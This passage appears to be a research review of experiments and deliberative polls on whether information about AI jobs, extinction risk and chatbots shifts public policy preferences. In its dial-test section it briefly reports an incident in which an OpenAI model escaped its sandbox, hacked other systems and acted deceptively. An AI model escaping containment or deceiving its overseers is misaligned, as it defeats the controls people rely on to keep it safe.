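This is good evidence that information about AI can change a policy preference for at least several days. But the preference was about where government should use AI, not how it should regulate the companies that make it. The workers were also paid to read the comments, so they probably read them more closely than people usually read the news.

### Two months later

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception, which is also the largest recent experiment. It included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Everyone outside the control group read a statement by an invented politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, the optimistic version predicted new jobs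 and promised to promote AI, and a balanced version combined the two.

In the control group, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement, which is closest to what people hear in normal life, also raised it, by 4.0 points.

Support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after every statement, even the optimistic one. If praising AI raises support for regulation about as much as warning about it does, the content of the warning probably doesn't explain the increase. Simply thinking about AI may lead people to select more policies from a list.

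Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. If people dropped out at similar rates from every group, the follow-up included about 690 readers of the pessimistic statement and 870 people from the control group. A survey of that size would usually have detected a 6.7-point effect that had lasted in full, but it could easily have missed one half as large. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened during those two months and may also have made people forget a short text about AI.

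The experiment also tested whether people would act on their views. Participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions, and 45% of the control group said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement did not significantly change that share, while the optimistic one lowered it by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign.

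Talking about job losses may even discourage political engagement. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) compared a message that AI replaces jobs with a message that it creates them, in experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Those who read that AI replaces jobs reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments. This is hard to reconcile with the petition results, where the optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign. Nobody has shown that warnings about jobs make people more politically active on AI.

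### Why worry doesn't become support

Many people may have already heard the warnings. In the three-country experiment, 66% of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median forecast among Americans was that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was two years away. A forecast of 2030 gives someone who expects it that soon no new reason to be alarmed.

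Two results fit this explanation. The pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic, and comments about AI's risks hardly affected Mechanical Turk workers who were already skeptical. But the explanation can't account for why policy preferences stayed the same when people did learn something. Menon and Zhang's readers became more concerned but didn't want different policies. In earlier experiments by Zhang, which Haslberger and colleagues summarize, information about automation changed factual beliefs but not policy preferences.

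An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation is likely to affect the labor market. The findings made people less worried and shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Accurate information will not always increase support for more government action, because some people start out more afraid than the evidence warrants.

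People may also think that AI will take other people's jobs. *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (NationofChange, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey in which only 4% of white workers and 12% of Black workers expected AI to replace their own job. *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* (Common Dreams) describes a poll of working-class voters for Working Families Power, a group that wants government to intervene. In that poll, 73% were worried about job losses in the country and 62% about effects on themselves or people close to them. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about something they don't expect.

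Telling people how technology could affect their own jobs sometimes changes their policy preferences. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that changing workers' estimates of their own risk of losing their job to automation changed their policy preferences, mostly among those who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. But when Zhang gave people job-specific information, their preferences did not change. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports only modest responses, on average, to news about how technology will affect routine or white-collar work. Lundgren and Tallberg found no differences between occupations in support for AI regulation, which also suggests that people aren't thinking mainly of their own jobs.

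Menon and Zhang suspect that some of their readers didn't believe the forecast. In 2024, a prediction that AI would replace nurses and engineers within two years may have sounded like hype, while 2060 may have sounded more sensible. They did not test this explanation. It would explain why the early dates caused so little worry, but not why people who did become more worried still didn't support more action. In the energy experiment, the message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist, so a more authoritative messenger might not help much.

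The remaining explanation is that people don't see how the policy on offer would fix the problem. The best evidence comes from the energy experiment. The positive message was about saving energy in buildings, and it raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly four times as much as it lowered support for regulating AI companies. Other experiments fit too:

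- In a Spanish experiment that Haslberger and colleagues describe, information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.
- In another, described by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of AI doing the most frequent core task of their own job. This affected their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.
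- Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed some of 2,000 American and British managers a video on how AI displaces workers. It reduced the managers' intended use of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect on a decision that was theirs to make.

A campaign for a particular law would therefore do better to explain the harm that the law addresses than to say that AI is advancing quickly. But Menon and Zhang's results don't fit this explanation well either. They offered limits on automation, a very direct policy response to it, and reading the forecasts didn't make people want those limits more. Fear of job loss may be unusually hard to turn into demand for policy, since some people see automation as a normal part of economic life and not as particularly unfair. None of these experiments settles whether warnings of human extinction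 work differently.

### Would the results be the same today?

Most of these experiments took place before AI was common at work. In February 2023, only 15% of the Mechanical Turk workers were familiar with ChatGPT. Two years later, about 30% of American workers were using generative AI at work, and AI has become far more capable since. Haslberger and his coauthors acknowledge that their results reflect an early stage, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). As companies use AI more, people may start to fear for their own jobs, and who wins and who loses will become clearer.

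It is hard to say which way this would push the results. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work is easier to believe for people who already use a chatbot for some of their own. But fewer people would be hearing the forecast for the first time, and some will have formed firm opinions. Party loyalty could also matter more. In early 2023, Democrats and Republicans on Mechanical Turk had similar views on AI in government. If the parties take opposite sides, people may start to judge a message by who is behind it.

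None of the experiments shows what happens when people hear about AI every week for a year. A single text may be too weak to change a policy preference, but repetition could build up an effect that no survey experiment would find. Or the effect of each new story could replace that of the last one instead of adding to it. A deliberative poll gives people much more time to learn and discuss what they have learned, but it still doesn't reproduce years of ordinary news.

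Researchers have designed several new experiments, mostly to test whether personal information works better. *AI Survey France* is a plan to show about 5,000 people how exposed their own occupation is to AI. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, tests what happens when researchers correct people's beliefs about the risk to their own job. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which received ethics approval in June 2026, is planned to have 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. A comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.25 standard deviations, or 12 percentage points on an evenly split question. That is nearly twice the effect of the pessimistic statement on demand for intervention, so the experiment could easily fail to detect an effect even if the information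 works.

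## Experiments with messages about human extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People have argued since then about whether it is good to tell the public this. Part of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is, which surveys can't settle. But people also disagree about how the message affects those who hear it, and experiments can test that.

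### The dispute

Some campaigners talk about extinction because they think it is what's at stake. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For someone who believes that title, the drawback of a campaign about chatbots and jobs is that the public might get the laws it asks for, and those laws might do nothing about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything.

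Some critics say the extinction message distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from today's harms by bringing hype and investment to AI, giving technology executives a prominent place in the debate, and keeping the discussion on systems that don't exist yet. The paper questions most of these links. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment need not mean less attention to bias or fraud. But executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, and so could the message about extinction if it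 is very abstract and openly plays down current problems.

Other critics accept that the risk is real but think the message fails to mobilize people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

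Trippenbach and his coauthors took these ideas from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The 1983 film *The Day After* is a difficult case for their argument because it was also about mass death, yet it affected opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many people still remembered the Second World War.

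### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on ordinary readers. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

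In each experiment, three main groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms to society, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

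In February, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question could mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three questions.

The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the answers. "Weak" marks an effect that was significant on its own but not after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would usually come out significant by chance. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

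| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (weak) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (weak) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (may be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (weak) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
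| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (weak) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

Headlines about extinction made people think that AI was more capable of causing it. The effect was small, about 6–7% of the length of the five-point scale, but nearly the same in two separate samples. Most of the estimates for immediate harm were also positive, so if anything, reading about one danger of AI made people slightly more inclined to believe in the others.

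The exception is the May estimate of −0.42. People who had read about extinction judged immediate harms less significant, as the distraction argument predicts, though the result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The effect did not reappear in June, and that estimate's margin of error is about 0.3 points, so a drop of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. There may still be a small distraction effect, but it would not worry many critics.

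In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of both, if they happened, about the same, which is strange if they were picturing everyone on Earth dying. Perhaps the wording was too abstract, or perhaps a ten-point scale is too coarse to show the difference. Either way, campaigners can't assume that a frightening headline conveys the stakes.

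The experiments are less informative about attention. Participants can give every risk a higher score, but a newspaper that runs a story about extinction on its front page has less room there for one about biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also chose what participants read, so they couldn't observe whether stories about extinction displace other stories in the news.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders have limited attention too. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Readers could stay just as worried about bias while a legislature spent its time on something else. Hoes qualified the conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term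 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

In their May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people about their support for AI governance and policies. The project also included a measure of whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. But the article reports no results for any of these questions or for the petition. Its findings are about what people believe AI can do, so they don't show whether reading about extinction changes what people want from government.

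### Which messages would make people act?

Trippenbach and his coauthors tested messages as well as arguing about them. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. They say openly that they want to mobilize the public, but that goal gives them no obvious reason to prefer one message over another. They describe themselves as people who were moved to action by warnings of mortal danger, so their finding that the same warnings don't move most people goes against their own experience.

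In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

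Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among adults aged 18 to 24.

A computer drew the messages at random, so none of them could win by always appearing next to weak ones. But there was no control group, and the researchers didn't measure support for any policy. The result only ranks the six themes against each other. Jobs could finish first and existential risk last whether all six themes persuaded people or none did.

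With three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower a theme's average substantially, as happened with mental health. One message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did very poorly. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The paper still recommends mental health as one of the everyday concerns to campaign on, but it bases this mainly on polls and the public reaction to news about suicides rather than on its experiment.

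The relatively good result for weapons of mass destruction also blurs the distinction between catastrophic and concrete risks, since these weapons could kill a great many people and people know what they are. Extinction messages may do badly because people can't picture how AI would kill them. If so, a message that describes how it could happen might work better.

Trippenbach and colleagues find further support in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that the statement did little to make people look for information about laws. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

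The closest thing to a direct test of mobilization comes from Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements. It proposed the experiment in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding application, saying that the AI safety movement had failed to turn "passive concern into active participation". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur, describes the trial that followed in March 2026. It was randomized and preregistered, and 3,467 British adults took part. After people had spent time reading about AI harms, the Lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act:

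| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to set the most mobilizing harm at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, far more than the about 3% who signed in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. To know whether messages about extinction are a poor way to get signatures, we would need to compare the share who signed after reading about each harm.

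Extinction has now ranked last in two quite different studies, but their results were less consistent at the top. Jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind environmental damage in the British one. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That fits the experiments in which forecasts of job losses worried people without changing the policies they supported.

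People may worry most about one harm from AI but be more willing to act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in the Lab's research, and therefore describes it as the most likely cause of protest. But on the Lab's index, people were most willing to act on environmental damage.

The forum post also compares two real campaigns. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which the post describes as the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. A petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. The post also misdescribes the march. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug,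 a group that focuses on existing harms, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

Extinction is a more persuasive argument when people are asked about the technology than when they are asked to act. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, found that respondents' top reasons not to develop advanced AI were replacement and extinction. About 64% wanted an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. These findings are compatible with the message tests, because someone can think extinction is an excellent reason to stop and still not write to a representative about it.

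### Would concrete messages lead to the same laws?

Soares could object that even if concrete harms mobilize more people, they mobilize them for goals other than AI safety. For example, a town that blocks a data center because of its water use has not made AI safer.

Trippenbach and colleagues answer with a theory of spillover, in which public anger about a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections. Governments could then use these measures against catastrophic risks as well. They cite as a precedent how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy became a single environmental agenda.

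They also warn that a campaign about chatbots and children might end with age limits and content warnings, after which the public would consider the problem solved. Companies could also fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic. Their message test doesn't show which of these outcomes is more likely, because it only measured what people found compelling.

### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines or a one-line message may be too little to convey an unfamiliar argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied the effect of spending an hour on one. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. Audience members asked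 questions for another 13 minutes.

Before and after, people could answer an anonymous survey on their phones. It asked for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The researchers could match completed before and after surveys for 89 of the about 180 people in the room.

Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this was an increase of only one range, as people chose from seven ranges such as 40–60%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

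| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all. The change among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.)

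The audience was highly unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about a book with a very blunt title, and half of those who answered both surveys already put the risk at around 50% or higher. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% on a similar question, though it did not ask them to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Self-selection alone doesn't explain why answers changed during the event, but it means we can't expect the same change in people who would never have come. Those who answered both surveys may also have been the most engaged. If nobody else in the room changed their mind, the average shift for the whole audience was only about 3 points.

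The lack of a control group matters less than usual here, because little else could have changed people's minds within an hour. A more likely problem is that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously. Both researchers were also on stage, one of them as the book's author. The larger shifts among newcomers suggest that at least some people learned something, because politeness alone would affect experts too, but newcomers may also defer more to a speaker.

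The surveys also measured agreement with the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These figures are weak evidence about legislation, because the statement describes a priority and doesn't mention any law. The Harvard surveys included no questions about a ban, a treaty or a testing requirement.

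The surveys also ended when the event did, so they can't measure whether its effects lasted. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects of short statements about AI and jobs were gone after two months. An hour of discussion may affect people for longer than a short text does.

### Extinction and support for particular laws

A few tests have asked about regulation directly. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This effect would be much larger than any in the randomized experiments on jobs and energy. But the wording suggests that the figures come from asking readers whether the explainer had changed their minds, in which case some may have said yes to be agreeable.

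More recent evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show how much they like what they are hearing. The firm ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script went from current problems to future catastrophes and then to six policies:

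- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script's argument for worrying was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

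For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event, the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with people who might have dismissed future catastrophes as fearmongering now finding them plausible. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation, though they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

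Focus groups are too small and unrepresentative to show how large such an effect is, and these had no control group. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Still, the result fits what Trippenbach and colleagues say about concrete stories, since a real incident can make a catastrophe concrete. It also casts doubt on their conclusion that campaigners should avoid the subject of catastrophe.

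The first round may matter more for legislation. If people back safety testing and incident reports without fearing extinction, making them afraid can't add many supporters. Fear could make existing supporters care more, but neither round's measurements would show this.

A message about extinction could change opinion more on laws that are hard to justify without the risk of extinction. Someone can want a kill switch because of fraud or hacking, but few people would ban superintelligence because of electricity bills. Few voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll chose a ban on more powerful AI over mandatory standards. A randomized experiment could show one group the argument that AI might cause extinction, then ask everyone to choose between the same two policies.

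## Deliberative polls on AI

In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a cross-section of the public the same questions before and after a day or more of learning and discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, as Bzdek recounts in *Can deliberation save democracy?* (2026). Fishkin now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab has run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper that uses their results as a standard to judge how chatbots influence people's views.

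People who read short texts about AI hardly changed their policy preferences, but participants in a deliberative poll spend far longer on an issue. Such a poll also includes a control group, which the evening at Harvard lacked.

### How a deliberative poll works

The details vary, but most of Stanford's polls on AI follow these steps:

1. A polling firm recruits people who resemble the population and gives them a first survey.
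2. The organizers invite some of them to deliberate and keep the others as a control group.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside experts check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software manages the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes if someone is rude.
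5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The panel answers them in front of all the groups.
6. Participants and the control group take the survey again.

Participants don't have to agree on anything, whereas members of a citizens' assembly write joint recommendations. The result of the poll is the change in their individual answers, compared with the change in the control group:

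Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

If support for a law rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 64% among controls, the event raised support by (72 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 8 percentage points.

Opinions can change a lot in a deliberative poll. In 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for a poll called America in One Room. Bzdek reports that support among Republican participants for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%. The Republicans had learned that undocumented immigrants pay taxes and have low crime rates, and the Democrats had learned what the bonds would cost. Both groups learned about the policy itself, while the forecasts of AI job losses didn't include that kind of information.

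The survey after the event also shows which opinions people keep after hearing counterarguments. Someone who still supports a proposal after a weekend of hearing objections to it probably means it, even if the percentage in favor hasn't changed. Short messages can't show this because readers rarely hear the other side or get to ask about their concerns.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

Most deliberative polls on AI have been about how companies should design products. An exception is the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll on proposals from Colorado's AI Act. The act covered algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, such as who gets a job or an apartment, but did not cover chatbots.

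Colorado's original act required organizations to tell people before using a high-risk AI system on them. If the system's decision went against someone, the organization had to explain why, let them correct wrong information and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. (Colorado has since replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Proskauer.) Participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of the companies that develop AI systems and the organizations that use them.

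| Sample | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

Of the deliberative polls on AI discussed here, this one is the most relevant to whether learning changes which laws people want, because its proposals came from a real statute and a control group answered the same questions. The lab's project page describes the design but gives no opinion figures, so evidence on the direction of change has to come from polls on other AI questions.

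The sample sizes also limit what the poll could find. On a question that splits people evenly, an effect would have to be at least about 10 to 13 percentage points to be reliably detected in the national comparison, and about 20 to 26 points in Colorado. (The lower figures assume that people's first answers predict their second ones about as well as in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey.) Changes of that size do happen in deliberative polls, but they would be far larger than the 6.7 points by which Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention. If opinion in the Colorado sample didn't clearly change, that would be weak evidence that deliberation makes no difference.

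Support may also have little room to grow. In the Program for Public Consultation's survey, 79% of Americans already favored government-approved tests for AI that makes important decisions. When a proposal starts out that popular, deliberation can more easily reveal its drawbacks than win many new supporters.

### Norwegians became more favorable to AI in government

The clearest figures with a control group come from Norway. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports on two one-day events in June and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In all, 118 people deliberated and 89 formed the control group. They rated their support for three uses of AI by the government on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly):

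| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where refugees settle | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.9 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.8 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +1.0 |

All three effects are statistically significant and large, at about 13–17% of the length of the scale. In the experiments with short texts on AI's energy use and risks, support for regulation changed by about 3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Norwegians were judging how government should use AI, not how it should regulate companies. But the Mechanical Turk experiment also asked about government use, and comments about AI had little effect on opinions about parole. In Norway, participants went on average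 from opposing the use of AI for parole decisions to slightly favoring it.

Participants also felt better informed, with ratings of their own knowledge of AI rising by 0.4 points on a five-point scale while the control group's barely changed. In the energy experiment, reading a short text had made people feel less informed, so a day of discussion may get people past the stage of noticing how little they know.

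In this case, learning made people more permissive on all three questions. The same people might have become more demanding on other questions about the same systems, such as whether an independent body should audit them.

### Chatbots: more trust, less tolerance for secrecy

Meta, which owns Facebook, sponsored a much larger poll in October 2023. Stanford's lab ran it with the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, and 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Another 1,108 served as controls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should behave.

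The table shows the percentage of participants who held each view before and after.

| View | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |
| Against chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
| For using past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
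| Against making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 54 → 64 | 71 → 79 | 67 → 71 | 61 → 71 |
| For making them as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |

People came to like AI more, but they also objected more to companies using it without their knowledge. Opposition to secret use rose by a statistically significant amount in all four countries on both questions. Support for open use also rose in all four, but the change in average scores was statistically significant only in Spain and, on the question about past conversations, in the United States.

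Chang and colleagues report average scores on a 0–10 scale for 26 questions. Americans' scores changed significantly on nine questions, when one or two would be expected by chance. Six of the nine moved toward tighter limits on chatbots, such as not letting a chatbot built for one task answer questions about other things. Only one moved clearly toward looser limits, with Americans becoming more willing to let entertainment chatbots say things that some people find offensive. The other two were about giving users more control.

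In these results, Americans became more optimistic about AI in general after deliberating, but their views on specific rules mostly became stricter. Surveys often treat optimism about AI as the opposite of wanting limits on it.

After deliberating, participants still seemed to want chatbots to disclose that they are machines, but less intrusively. At first, 34% of Americans wanted a reminder with every answer. Afterwards, only 19% did, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a notice at registration. Just 3% thought that no notice was necessary.

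Part of the change came from people who had no opinion at first. Among Americans, support for using past conversations when users can delete them rose by 11 points, while the share answering "do not know" fell by 8 points. Most of the increase could have come from these people making up their minds, with few opponents changing sides. Forming an opinion is a real effect of learning, but it differs from persuasion, and the percentage in favor doesn't distinguish the two.

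Deliberation also left participants only partly informed. The briefing contained the answers to five factual questions about chatbots, and Americans improved on all five. They improved most, by at least 15 points, on what it means when a chatbot hallucinates. But even after considering the arguments carefully, only 37% could pick out an accurate definition of how chatbots work, up from 30%.

### AI agents: permission with conditions

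In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India similar questions about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the project. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

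Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

These announcements give no before-and-after figures, so they don't show how much of the openness came from the deliberation. But the pattern is close to the one for chatbots in 2023. Meta held another forum in 2024 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Participants there also supported agents that remember conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. They also favored humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, an idea that had divided people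 more in 2023.

Participants' approval depended on conditions that companies may not meet unless a law makes them, so it is not support for leaving AI unregulated. The forums were about what AI products should do, which leaves open whether participants wanted such a law.

### Is it the reading, the experts or the discussion?

A control group that does nothing between the two surveys can show that the event as a whole changed opinions, but not which part of it did. In Norway, the estimated effect combines the effects of the reading, the discussion and the experts. If the reading alone caused most of the change, a government could get almost the same result by mailing everyone a good leaflet.

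To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups: one that does nothing, one that only reads the briefing, and one that attends the whole event. The difference between the last two would be the combined effect of discussion and experts. A fourth group that reads the briefing and questions experts, but has no small-group discussion, could separate those two effects.

Some indirect evidence suggests that discussion affects opinions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) linked transcripts to survey answers from a 2021 deliberation on political, climate and economic reforms in the United States, with 617 participants in 116 groups. They used a language model to classify 6,232 statements. Groups in which people expressed more support for a proposal moved further toward it, even when the analysis adjusted for their initial opinions. The link was stronger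 when people justified what they said, but not when they brought up new information.

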